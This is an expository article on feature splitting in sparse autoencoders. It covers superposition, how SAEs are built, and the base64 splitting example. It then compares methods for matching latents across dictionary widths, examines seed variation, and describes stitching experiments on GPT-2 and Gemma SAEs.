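# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders as the dictionary grows

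## Sparse autoencoders and the first observations of splitting

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites the internal activity of another, much more complex network as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a latent, and researchers choose the number of latents before training. When they train a larger dictionary on the same activity, one broad latent often gives way to several narrower ones, a pattern called feature splitting. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) named the pattern in *Towards Monosemanticity* after they saw a latent for one kind of computer-encoded text split into three, and then into many more.

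SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a network computes by breaking it into parts that people can understand one at a time. Splitting complicates this because, if the parts change with dictionary size, it is unclear which set of parts, if any, describes the network.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers into a score for each possible next token. In a common kind of layer called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), each number is the output of one neuron. A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 numbers per token, which form a vector, or a point in 512-dimensional space.

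Reading such a list one neuron at a time mostly fails. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explained why in a plain-language account in 2024: each concept is spread over many neurons, which each help represent many concepts. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an older image classifier responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

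The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The paper assumes that a network represents a feature, meaning a property of the input, as a direction in the space of activations. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network that uses these nearly perpendicular directions can store more features than it has neurons. The features then interfere with each other, because reading one also picks up a little of its neighbours. But if each feature is rarely active, two neighbours are seldom active together, and the network can filter out the small errors. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions, it kept only the two most important if all five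 were always active. When the features were sparse, it stored additional ones, using directions that were not all at right angles.

Mixed neurons can arise in other ways too. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that perpendicular features also produce them if the feature directions lie at an angle to the neurons. Bricken and colleagues found mixed neurons even in models they had trained so that only one neuron was active at a time. They explain this with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is on in only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly when the neuron is on and guesses among the other three when it is off, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is on in two contexts, the model always guesses between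 two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so the mixed neuron gives the lower loss. This persuaded them to give up on building a model with clean neurons and to look for a better set of units in an ordinary model after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes one number per latent, the latent's activation:

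$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e\,(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_e$ is a pattern, and the encoder measures how strongly $x$ matches it. The vectors $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, so a latent whose pattern matches too weakly is simply off. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the latents that are on:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

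Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. If only latents 7 and 40 are active, with strengths 3.0 and 0.5, the reconstruction is $b_d + 3.0\,d_7 + 0.5\,d_{40}$.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

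The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the latent activations and pushes most of them to zero. In the example with latents 7 and 40, the penalty is 3.5λ. The coefficient λ weights the penalty against the reconstruction error, so a higher value gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) arrived at the same kind of loss in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

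The decoder directions are all constrained to length one. Otherwise, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead*, training could halve every activation and double the length of every decoder direction. This would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or increasing sparsity.

The width, or dictionary size, of a finished SAE is the number of latents it contains. Its L0 is the average number of latents active on an input, which can be far smaller than the width. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and in each of them fewer than 300 latents were active on the average token. Researchers want to keep L0 low, but they penalise the L1 sum instead because a count provides no useful gradient for training. The L1 penalty also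 pushes the SAE to understate the strength of latents that should be active.

Later variants control sparsity more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest latents on each input, so the researcher sets L0 by choosing *k* and needs no L1 penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained this type on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The JumpReLU SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues learns a separate threshold for each latent, sets anything below it to zero, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

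With more latents than dimensions, there are endlessly many ways to add up decoder directions and land on the same activation vector. Only the demand for sparsity picks one out. What an SAE returns therefore depends on the network, on the penalty and on the width, and nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that a latent matches anything the network itself represents. Shi and colleagues prefer the word "latent" to "feature" for this reason, and they stress that the width is a setting someone chose, whereas the number of features in the network is unknown. (Bricken and colleagues, writing earlier, call the latents features, which is how feature splitting got its name.)

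### One base64 latent becomes three

Bricken and colleagues studied a deliberately small transformer (the standard design for language models) with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, and then trained SAEs on 8 billion of its MLP activation vectors. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents. The first three in the main series, A/0, A/1 and A/2, have 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents. The L1 coefficient is the same throughout the series, so differences between the dictionaries are due to width, apart from random variation in training.

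The latents were far easier to understand than the neurons. One author scored samples of both on a 14-point scale without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not guess what it represented, and the median latent scored 12. This matters for splitting because the way a dictionary divides up is only interesting if its entries make sense.

The clearest case of splitting involves base64, a way of writing arbitrary data, such as an image file, using a set of 64 ordinary characters (upper- and lower-case letters, digits, "+" and "/"). The 512-latent dictionary has one base64 latent, which seems to be active on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-latent dictionary has three, which together cover the same tokens, and the 16,384-latent dictionary has many more. The broad latent is the parent, and the three narrower ones are its children and each other's siblings.

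Two of the children are easy to tell apart because one is active mainly on letters within base64 and the other mainly on digits. Both raise the scores of nearly the same next tokens, fragments like "zf" and "Gp", but the digit latent raises the scores of tokens made of digits much less than the letter latent does.

Bricken and colleagues trace this to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model reads it. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits, so it cuts the string "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp". If the current token is a lone "8", the next one therefore cannot be another digit, even when the base64 string is random. A model can predict the next token better if it treats digits differently, and this one evidently does.

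The digit latent's sensible effect on the next token is fairly good evidence that the wider dictionary picked up something real. The SAE's loss has a term for rebuilding activations but none for the model's predictions, so training did not guarantee this effect.

Bricken and colleagues could see no rule for when the third latent was active until they noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces in a row. They then decoded the strings that most activated each of the three latents. The top strings for the third latent contained stretches that decoded to ASCII, the standard code for plain characters, while none of the top strings for the other two did. The comparison covers only the strongest activations, but the finding is striking because nobody had thought to ask whether a one-layer model distinguishes base64 that encodes readable text from base64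 that does not.

Bricken and colleagues partly checked whether such latents are a fluke by training a second transformer from a different random start and fitting a dictionary of the same size to it. The new dictionary contained a close counterpart of the letter latent, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two latents' activations. They caution that this agreement rules out a one-off accident, but could still come from an artifact that the method produces consistently.

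Other latents split as the base64 one does. The narrow dictionaries contain latents that are active on one token wherever it occurs, such as a "P" that begins a word. This is odd because the model could learn which tokens tend to follow "P" without using MLP neurons. Wider dictionaries resolve the puzzle, because they have many "P" latents, each for a different context and with different effects on the next token. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", and latents for technical prose split into latents for particular branches of mathematics and physics. Cunningham and colleagues found separate apostrophe latents within a single dictionary, including one for apostrophes that mostly precede an "s", one for those in "I'll" and "they'll", and one for those in "don't" and "won't". This suggests that several latents can share one concept,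 but it doesn't show splitting, since they did not compare dictionaries of different widths.

### The conjecture of "true features"

To explain these observations, Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an idealized set of "true features", which dictionary learning would return if the dictionary could be unlimited in size. In their account, many of these features form tight clusters whose members have similar directions because they have similar effects on the model's output. For example, all the features for full stops would raise the score of a capitalised word. A dictionary too narrow to give each member its own latent covers the cluster with one broader, less specific latent. In a wider dictionary, this latent splits into separate latents for the members.

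If this were right, the exact width of the dictionary would matter less, because a dictionary of the wrong size would still show the true features, only at a coarser resolution. A narrow dictionary would be a usable summary of a wide one, which would help with large models, where nobody can read every latent. One could learn from the base64 latent that the model handles base64, then look at its children for the details. The strange latents would also make sense, with the "P" latent being a collapsed cluster and the puzzling third base64 latent being a member of a cluster that has split. The theory of superposition would need revision, because Elhage and colleagues' picture of features that push each other apart and spread out evenly does not predict clusters.

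It is a conjecture, and their own data do not settle it. No one can train an unlimited dictionary, and as they widened theirs they kept finding more latents and rarer ones, with no sign of having run out. They also raise a doubt about the latents for "the". A model could represent "the" and the subject separately and combine them, so it is unclear why it would have one unit for "the" in physics and another for "the" in mathematics. The model may in fact represent them separately, and the L1 penalty, which is lower for one active latent than for two, may have pushed the SAE too far towards sparsity. They lean towards thinking that the specialised units are at least partly real. If the model kept "the" and physics separate, it could only add the scores for words that follow "the" to the scores for words common in physics, whereas a dedicated unit can favour precisely the nouns that follow "the"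 in a physics text. That is a plausible reason for a model to build such units, but it does not show that this model did. The same doubt applies to the digit latent, since "base64" and "a lone digit" could be two separate properties that the SAE has fused.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set would do as well), complete (nothing the network represents is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones). The "true features" of the conjecture would be canonical units, and a wide enough SAE would find them. Splitting puts this in question because a latent that divides when the dictionary grows does not look atomic, and the latents it splits into may divide in turn.

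The base64 digits suggest that splitting uncovers concepts the network already has. As evidence that it creates them instead, Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with two underlying features, each a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieved a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two, over a wide range of penalty strengths. The loss therefore rewarded splitting even though there were no more features to find. Gao and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every point, but would reveal no structure.

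*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) likens the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer, perhaps without limit, as the ruler gets shorter. In a toy task with a known bound on the number of meaningful features, its feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew when the L1 penalty was adequate, but kept climbing when the penalty was weak. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives splitting from conditions that any dictionary must meet once training has minimised its loss, so splitting is harder to treat as evidence about the network alone.

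Leask and colleagues conclude that larger SAEs are unlikely to provide canonical units and that the choice of width is subjective, though they are unsure whether such units exist. Testing these claims requires knowing which latents in a wide dictionary split from which latents in a narrow one. Bricken and colleagues found the refined "P" latents by looking through the dictionary themselves, but a dictionary of 34 million latents is too large to search this way.

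## How latents are matched across dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers train the narrow SAE and the wide one separately, so latent 45 in one has no connection with latent 45 in the other. To call one latent the parent of another, they have to choose a similarity measure and a threshold. Most measures compare either the tokens on which two latents are active or the directions the latents add to the reconstruction. The two kinds of measure can disagree, and the choice of measure also affects whether the matches look like a family tree.

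### Comparing when latents are active

The obvious method is to run both SAEs over the same text, record each latent's activation on every token, and compute the cosine similarity between the list for a latent in one SAE and the list for a latent in the other. Activations are never negative, so the similarity is 1 if one list is a multiple of the other and 0 if the two latents are never active together.

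Matching latents by the cosine between their activations works badly for splitting, because a narrow child is inactive on most of its parent's tokens. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) consider a clean split, in which each child copies the parent's activation on its own part of the text and is off everywhere else. The cosine between parent and child is then the square root of the child's share of the parent's total squared activation. A child with half of that total has a cosine of 0.71, one with a tenth has 0.32, and one with a hundredth has 0.1, even though each child is active only where the parent is.

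Bricken and colleagues compare two latents with a masked cosine. They compute the cosine similarity of the latents' activations twice, first on only the tokens where one latent is active and then on only the tokens where the other is, and keep the larger result. In a clean split, every child scores 1 against its parent, even if the child is active on few tokens, because its activations equal the parent's on those tokens.

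Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that activations are either on (1) or off (0), and that the parent is active on 1,000 tokens. If a child is active on $n$ tokens, of which $m$ are also the parent's, the cosine on the child's tokens is

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

On the parent's tokens it is $\sqrt{m/1000}$, which is smaller whenever the child is active on fewer than 1,000 tokens. Three latents from a wider dictionary might compare with the parent like this:

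| Latent | Active tokens | Shared with the parent | Masked cosine | Ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 480 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| B | 440 | 430 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| C | 300 | 90 | 0.55 | 0.16 |

Bricken and colleagues draw a link between latents when their masked cosine exceeds about 0.4, so all three latents count as relatives of the parent. This is odd for C, because 70% of its activity occurs where the parent is inactive. With on/off activations, a cutoff of 0.4 requires the parent to be active on only 16% of the narrower latent's tokens ($0.4^2 = 0.16$). They chose 0.4 because it gave a graph small enough to draw that still showed some of the richness of splitting, not because anything in particular happens at that value.

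Keeping the larger of two results also has side effects. A latent that is active on 20,000 tokens, including all 1,000 of the parent's, scores 1, so a high masked cosine does not show which latent is broader. A latent that is active on only five tokens gets a link to any latent that shares just one of them, because $\sqrt{1/5}$ is 0.45. Bricken and colleagues leave the rarest latents out of their graph, which should remove many of these chance links.

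### The mathematics and physics graph

The main use of the masked cosine was to trace technical writing through three dictionaries. The smallest, with 512 latents, has three latents for tokens in technical settings. The dictionaries with 4,096 and 16,384 latents have separate latents for different technical subjects, and also for "the" and "a", which come before slightly different noun phrases.

The latents' effects on the next token also become more specific. A broad latent for "the" in mathematical prose raises the scores of general words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". In the 16,384-latent dictionary, a latent for machine learning text raises the scores of "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra and topology raises those of "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory raises those of "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". This is evidence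 that the links are meaningful, because the masked cosine uses only activations and no information about the next token.

However, latents at one level both split and merge to form the latents of the next, so a narrow latent can have several parents and the graph is not a tree. This fits poorly with the simplest picture of splitting, in which a broad latent breaks into pieces that belong only to it.

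How much merging the graph shows depends partly on the cutoff. Suppose the 210 tokens of latent C outside the parent all belong to a second broad latent. C's masked cosine with that latent is then at least $\sqrt{0.7}$, or 0.84. With a cutoff of 0.4, C has two parents and the graph shows a merger. With a cutoff of 0.6, only the second latent remains as a parent, and this part of the graph is a tree again. Bricken and colleagues' graph can't distinguish true mergers from links that appear only because the cutoff is low, but comparisons of decoder directions give some independent evidence.

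### Comparing decoder directions

A latent's decoder direction is fixed after training, so directions can be compared without running any text through the model. Bricken and colleagues found some evidence that latents with similar directions have similar meanings. They combined the directions from their three dictionaries and mapped them into two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The base64 latents formed one tight cluster, and the latents for Arabic script formed another.

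O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, traced splitting in a different kind of data by comparing decoder directions. They used an OpenAI model to turn the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers into embeddings, one vector per abstract, and trained TopK SAEs on these vectors. They matched each latent in a larger SAE to its nearest neighbour in a smaller one, meaning the latent with the highest decoder cosine similarity.

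Some latents recurred almost unchanged, with similar directions, activations and machine-written descriptions. Others differed in meaning from their nearest neighbour and were active on only some of the same abstracts, the pattern that indicates splitting under this method. A few had little in common with their nearest neighbour in meaning or activity.

A weakness of nearest-neighbour matching is that it gives every latent a parent, however distant, even when the smaller SAE misses the latent's topic entirely. Because it gives each latent exactly one parent, it produces a tree whatever the data are like, and could never have found the mergers in the mathematics and physics graph. O'Neill and colleagues also varied both width and sparsity across their three main SAEs, which had 3,072 latents with 16 active, 6,144 with 32, and 9,216 with 64. They found that neighbours became less similar as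 either number grew, so comparing these three SAEs mixes the effects of width and sparsity.

Leask and colleagues instead use a cutoff on decoder cosine similarity in stitching, a procedure that moves latents from one dictionary into another. They set the cutoff at 0.7 for SAEs trained on GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, and at 0.4 for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They chose both values through exploratory analysis, and the difference suggests that a cutoff tuned on one set of SAEs does not transfer to another.

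With a cutoff, a latent can have several parents or none. Leask and colleagues found latents in wide dictionaries that had high cosines with several latents in a narrower one. Because merging also appears under this second measure, Bricken and colleagues' low threshold is less likely to explain all of it. A cutoff of 0.7 can still miss some merging, though. A direction halfway between two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.707 with each, which just passes. An equal blend of three perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 0.577 with each, so it would appear to have no parents.

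One-to-one matching can show which latents survive as the dictionary grows. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on text embeddings from two models. Of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every wider SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When they matched latents by the correlation of their activations, with the same cutoff, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

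In the activation test, a parent latent can count as surviving even if it has split. By the square-root rule, a clean child reaches a correlation of 0.7 with its parent only if it has at least 49% of the parent. The rule is for cosines, but the correlation is nearly the same for latents that are rarely active. A parent that splits into two equal halves therefore has two possible partners and can count as a survivor, while one that splits into three equal parts counts as lost. Peng and colleagues also report a stricter version, exclusive matching, which keeps a pair only if neither latent has any other candidate and so would exclude the parent with two halves.

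### When the measures disagree

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the similarity of two latents' decoder directions doesn't constrain the similarity of their activations, or vice versa, even in SAEs that reconstruct perfectly. Two latents can have identical directions but never be active together, as siblings in a clean split might. They can also have identical activations but perpendicular directions, for instance if two separate properties always occur together in the text.

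The proof shows only what is possible. In practice there is some agreement, at least in small models. Bricken and colleagues compared latents from two separately trained one-layer transformers and found that pairs with similar activations also tended to help predict the same tokens. Their first measure, which compared the latents' effects on the scores of all possible next tokens, could miss this agreement. For example, two latents for "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations, had activations with a correlation of 0.98, but their effects were negatively correlated. Both latents predict the full stop that follows "pone", but their effects on thousands of implausible tokens were close to noise and outweighed the one effect that mattered. The agreement appeared once Bricken and colleagues counted only the effect on the token that actually came next.

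*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many pairs of latents have a high decoder cosine and how many of those also pass a test of their effect on the model's output. In DINOv2, a vision model, a larger share passed at layer 11 than at layer 6, so the same decoder cosine can be better evidence of a match in one layer than in another.

### Splitting as a relation between sets

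All the measures so far compare latents in pairs, but splitting involves a whole group. If a parent has ten descendants that each activate only when it does, no pairwise score shows whether together they cover all of the parent's activity or only a tenth of it.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define splitting for the group as a whole. They treat each latent as the set of inputs on which it is active. A broad latent $\theta$ has split into $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_r$ if

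$$\theta \approx \bigcup_{j=1}^{r} \theta_j \quad\text{and}\quad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \varnothing \ \text{ for } j \neq l$$

Together, the children activate on about the same inputs as the parent, and few inputs activate more than one child. The second condition is consistent with training for sparsity, since overlapping children would mean that several latents are active on an input where one might be enough.

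In the earlier example, suppose that A, B and C share no tokens. A and B together cover 910 of the parent's 1,000 tokens and add only 30 from outside, so they come close to a split. C covers the remaining 90 but adds 210 from outside. Including C lowers the overlap between the children's combined set and the parent's, as a fraction of all tokens in either set, from 0.88 to 0.81. On this definition C is a doubtful child, although its masked cosine is well above 0.4.

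The definition still needs a tolerance, because whether a group counts as a match depends on how much error the "≈" allows. It ignores the strength of activations, so a weak response counts as much as a strong one. It also doesn't specify how to find the right group among thousands of latents. As Zhang and colleagues note, separately trained dictionaries need not be nested, so the wider dictionary may have no group that fits a given parent well.

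Suvorikova and colleagues replace the yes-or-no link between latents with a percentage. Their method borrows from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods at the lowest cost. Each latent's weight is its share of the dictionary's total squared activation. The method distributes the weights of one dictionary over the latents of the other, and the penalty for moving weight is smaller between latents with similar activations. In a clean split considered in isolation, children that hold 50%, 30% and 20% of a parent's squared activation receive those same percentages of its weight.

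The two percentages for a pair of latents can differ widely. In one comparison, two latents from different SAEs both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost 99% of one latent's weight went to the other, but this made up only 55% of what the other received. The results also depend on the text. The same five small SAEs differed slightly more on stories about families than on stories about animals. These experiments compare SAEs of equal width, so the case for using the method on splitting rests on the idealised proof. In a full dictionary, all the latents compete for the same weight, so the fractions may be less clean.

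### Feature families within one dictionary

Broad and narrow latents also occur side by side in a single SAE. O'Neill and colleagues call such a group a feature family and build it from co-activation, meaning how often latents are active on the same abstract. They proceed as follows:

1. They keep only latents with clear meanings, which they test by asking a language model to predict from a latent's description whether it will be active on a new abstract.
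2. For every pair of latents $i$ and $j$, they count the abstracts on which both are active. They divide by the number on which $i$ is active, which gives the fraction of $i$'s abstracts that also activate $j$.
3. They discard values below 0.1.
4. From the remaining links they build a maximum spanning tree, which connects the latents through the strongest links while leaving out any that would close a loop.
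5. They point each link from the more frequently active latent to the less frequent one, so that it runs from general to specific.
6. Starting from each latent with no incoming link, they follow the links down and collect everything they reach as a family.
7. They remove the parents and build the tree again, for three rounds in all, to uncover smaller and overlapping families. When two families share more than 60% of their combined members, they count them as duplicates.

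The division in step 2 matters because a general latent is often active on far more abstracts than a specific one. For example, a latent for neural networks might be active on 10,000 abstracts and one for sparse neural networks on 500, with 450 in common. Dividing the overlap by the specific latent's count gives 0.9, but dividing it by the general latent's count gives 0.045, which is below the cutoff.

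Families were small, with a median of five to seven latents. In the astrophysics SAEs, a child was active together with its parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with a sibling, as expected if the children were separate subtopics of a shared theme. In the computer science SAEs, the ratio was between 1.2 and 3.5, so some of those families barely had the expected structure. Only 23% to 41% of latents belonged to a family that met the standard for clear meaning.

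In a family, the parent and child latents belong to the same dictionary and are often active on the same input, where both contribute to the reconstruction. In a family tree across sizes, the child belongs to a different dictionary, where it represents part of what the parent represented, and the two never contribute to the same reconstruction. Peng and colleagues found "music", "jazz" and "John Coltrane" latents in a single SAE with 131,072 latents. This does not show that a music latent in some smaller SAE split into the other two. If anything, it shows that the broad latent can exist alongside the narrow ones.

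The tree shape of a family comes partly from step 4, which removes loops. Zhang and colleagues argue that a lattice, in which a latent may sit below several broader ones, describes SAEs better. They also found that nested activations are weak evidence of nested meanings. In 36 SAEs trained on Gemma 2, they looked for the least active latent that covered at least 70% of a given latent's tokens. When this broader latent was fairly specific, active on under 1% of tokens, 70% of the pairs made sense as category and member, such as news media above Reuters and CNN. But for 87% of the narrower latents, the broader latent was active on at least 1% of tokens.

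Some apparent families may have nothing to do with meaning. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial clusters of points with no hierarchy among them, and the SAEs still produced a hierarchy. An ordinary ReLU latent is active for every point on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent that covers a cluster near the centre easily covers the clusters further out as well.

### Dead latents and different seeds

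Wide dictionaries tend to contain dead latents, meaning latents that are never active. A dead latent still has a decoder direction, so matching by direction can label it a child of a latent in the smaller dictionary, but its masked cosine is undefined because the formula divides by zero. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) handles this by excluding any latent whose encoder pattern and decoder direction have a cosine of 0.1 or less, which removes those that collapsed during training. O'Neill and colleagues had no dead latents by the end of training. Peng and colleagues had to strengthen the loss term that revives dead latents in one of their 131,072-latent SAEs because too many stayed dead otherwise. Unless researchers check for dead latents, a dictionary's stated width can overstate how many live latents were available as children.

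A bigger problem is that latents also differ between SAEs of the same width. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that changing only the seed, which sets the random numbers training starts from, produces a partly different dictionary, with less overlap in larger SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this with 96 SAEs of 16,384 latents, all trained on the same GPT-2 activations. On average, a latent had a counterpart with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other runs. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group almost never did. So if a quarter of the latents in one such SAE have no match in a wider one, retraining at the original width with a new seed might have left as many unmatched.

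Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that do not recur between runs still occupy, as a group, much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divides the region differently. This complicates the study of splitting, because a wider dictionary will also divide the region in its own way, and a matching rule may then report parents and children where the two dictionaries have only divided the region differently. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal width from their two transformers and found that the median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart. They suggested that some of the poor matches might similarly reflect different splittings.

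Whether splitting appears can depend on the seed. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports splitting in 5 of 20 runs with 512 latents, using artificial data with known features. Those SAEs recovered very few of the known features, so the rate is weak evidence about language models, but the variation between runs is a reason not to draw conclusions from a single pair of dictionaries.

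To separate the effect of width from that of the seed, researchers can apply the same matching rule to a second SAE of the same width trained with a different seed, and attribute to width only the mismatch beyond what this comparison shows. Peng and colleagues trained such controls for one of their two models, at widths of 512, 4,096 and 32,768. In that model's 4,096-latent SAE, 27% of directions lack a match in at least one wider SAE. Without the control, this could be due to the width, the seed or both. The control matters most for claims about splitting in wide dictionaries, because larger SAEs share fewer latents across seeds.

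## How much of a wider dictionary is new information

Some latents in a wide dictionary are children of broader latents in a narrow one, while others resemble none of the narrow dictionary's latents. A wide SAE with mostly child latents would describe the same information in finer pieces. If it has many unmatched latents, the narrow SAE may have missed some information. Leask and colleagues developed stitching to tell these cases apart.

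### How stitching works

Because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its active latents, researchers can copy a latent from one SAE into another without retraining either. The copied latent keeps its encoder pattern, so it is active on the same tokens, and its contribution is added to the sum. The two SAEs' constant offsets ($b_d$) also have to be blended, but they are so similar (a cosine of at least 0.997) that the method of blending hardly matters.

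Leask and colleagues applied this to eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths that double from 768 to 98,304. They also used two Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. For each pair, they proceed as follows:

1. They insert a latent from the wider SAE into the narrower one and measure the mean squared reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent has added something that was missing. If it rises, the latent has duplicated something already there.
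2. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they use decoder directions as a shortcut. If a latent's highest cosine with any latent in the narrower SAE is below the cutoff (0.7 for GPT-2, 0.4 for Gemma), they call it a novel latent. Otherwise it is a reconstruction latent.
3. They add all the novel latents to the narrower SAE.
4. They link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the narrower SAE that it matches, and swap each connected group as a unit. For example, if a narrow latent matches two wide ones, and one of those also matches a second narrow latent, the two wide latents replace the two narrow ones together.

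The insertion test in step 1 has a built-in threshold of its own. Suppose the narrow SAE leaves an error $e = x - \hat{x}$, and the inserted latent adds $a\,d$, where $a$ is its activation and $d$ is its decoder direction, with length one. Leaving aside the small change in offset, the squared error becomes

$$\|e - a\,d\|^2 = \|e\|^2 - 2a\,(e \cdot d) + a^2$$

Adding the latent lowers the squared error only if $e \cdot d$ is greater than $a/2$, meaning that the narrow SAE missed more than half of what the latent adds. Suppose the latent has an activation of 4. If the narrow SAE missed its contribution entirely, the squared error falls by 16. If the narrow SAE had already rebuilt all of it, the error rises by 16. If it had rebuilt three quarters, the error rises by 8, so the latent looks redundant and counts as a reconstruction latent, even though a quarter of its contribution is new.

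### What the novel latents add

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest GPT-2 SAE, 657 have no close match in the 768-latent SAE, meaning that their cosine similarity to every latent there is below the cutoff. Adding all 657 to the narrower SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. When Leask and colleagues inserted latents one at a time, those below the cutoff mostly reduced the error and those above it mostly increased it, so cosine similarity is a reasonable shortcut for predicting which latents reduce the error in this pair of SAEs.

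One of the 657 responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the narrower SAE have cosines of only about 0.3 with it. Leask and colleagues compared the two SAEs' errors on tokens where this latent is active and on tokens where it is not:

| SAE | Error when inactive | Error when active | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |
| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |

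Both SAEs do worse on the "make sure" tokens, so those tokens are harder to reconstruct even with a dedicated latent. But the narrow SAE falls further behind the wide one there, by 0.77 instead of 0.48. The average over all 657 latents shows a similar pattern. This is better evidence of missing information than the overall 10%, because it shows that the narrow SAE's extra error is larger on the tokens where the novel latents are active.

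Adding novel latents raises L0, because the stitched SAE gains active latents and loses none. Swapping the reconstruction latents then lowers L0 on average. If each parent latent split cleanly, exactly one child would be active wherever the parent was, and L0 would stay the same. The fall suggests that some latents from the wider SAE each replace two from the narrower one, or that the children are inactive on some tokens where the parent was active.

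The effect of swaps on reconstruction is less clear. Leask and colleagues report that the swapping step improves reconstruction on average as they move from one dictionary to the next, but that individual swaps generally make it worse. Both can be true if a few swaps help a lot, or if swaps work better once the novel latents are in place.

For the two narrowest SAEs, swapping old latents for their counterparts must reduce the error overall, assuming the process ends at the wider SAE. The error is 2.72 at 768 latents and 2.22 at 1,536, a gap of 0.50. The novel latents close about 0.27 of this gap, so the swaps must close the remaining 0.23. Almost half of the improvement comes from latents that supposedly re-express what the narrow SAE already represented. They evidently do so more accurately, and a simple division into "new" and "old" information doesn't capture this gain in accuracy.

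The full GPT-2 series shows how much there is to gain from width:

| Width | L0 | Error | Prediction loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 94.2% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

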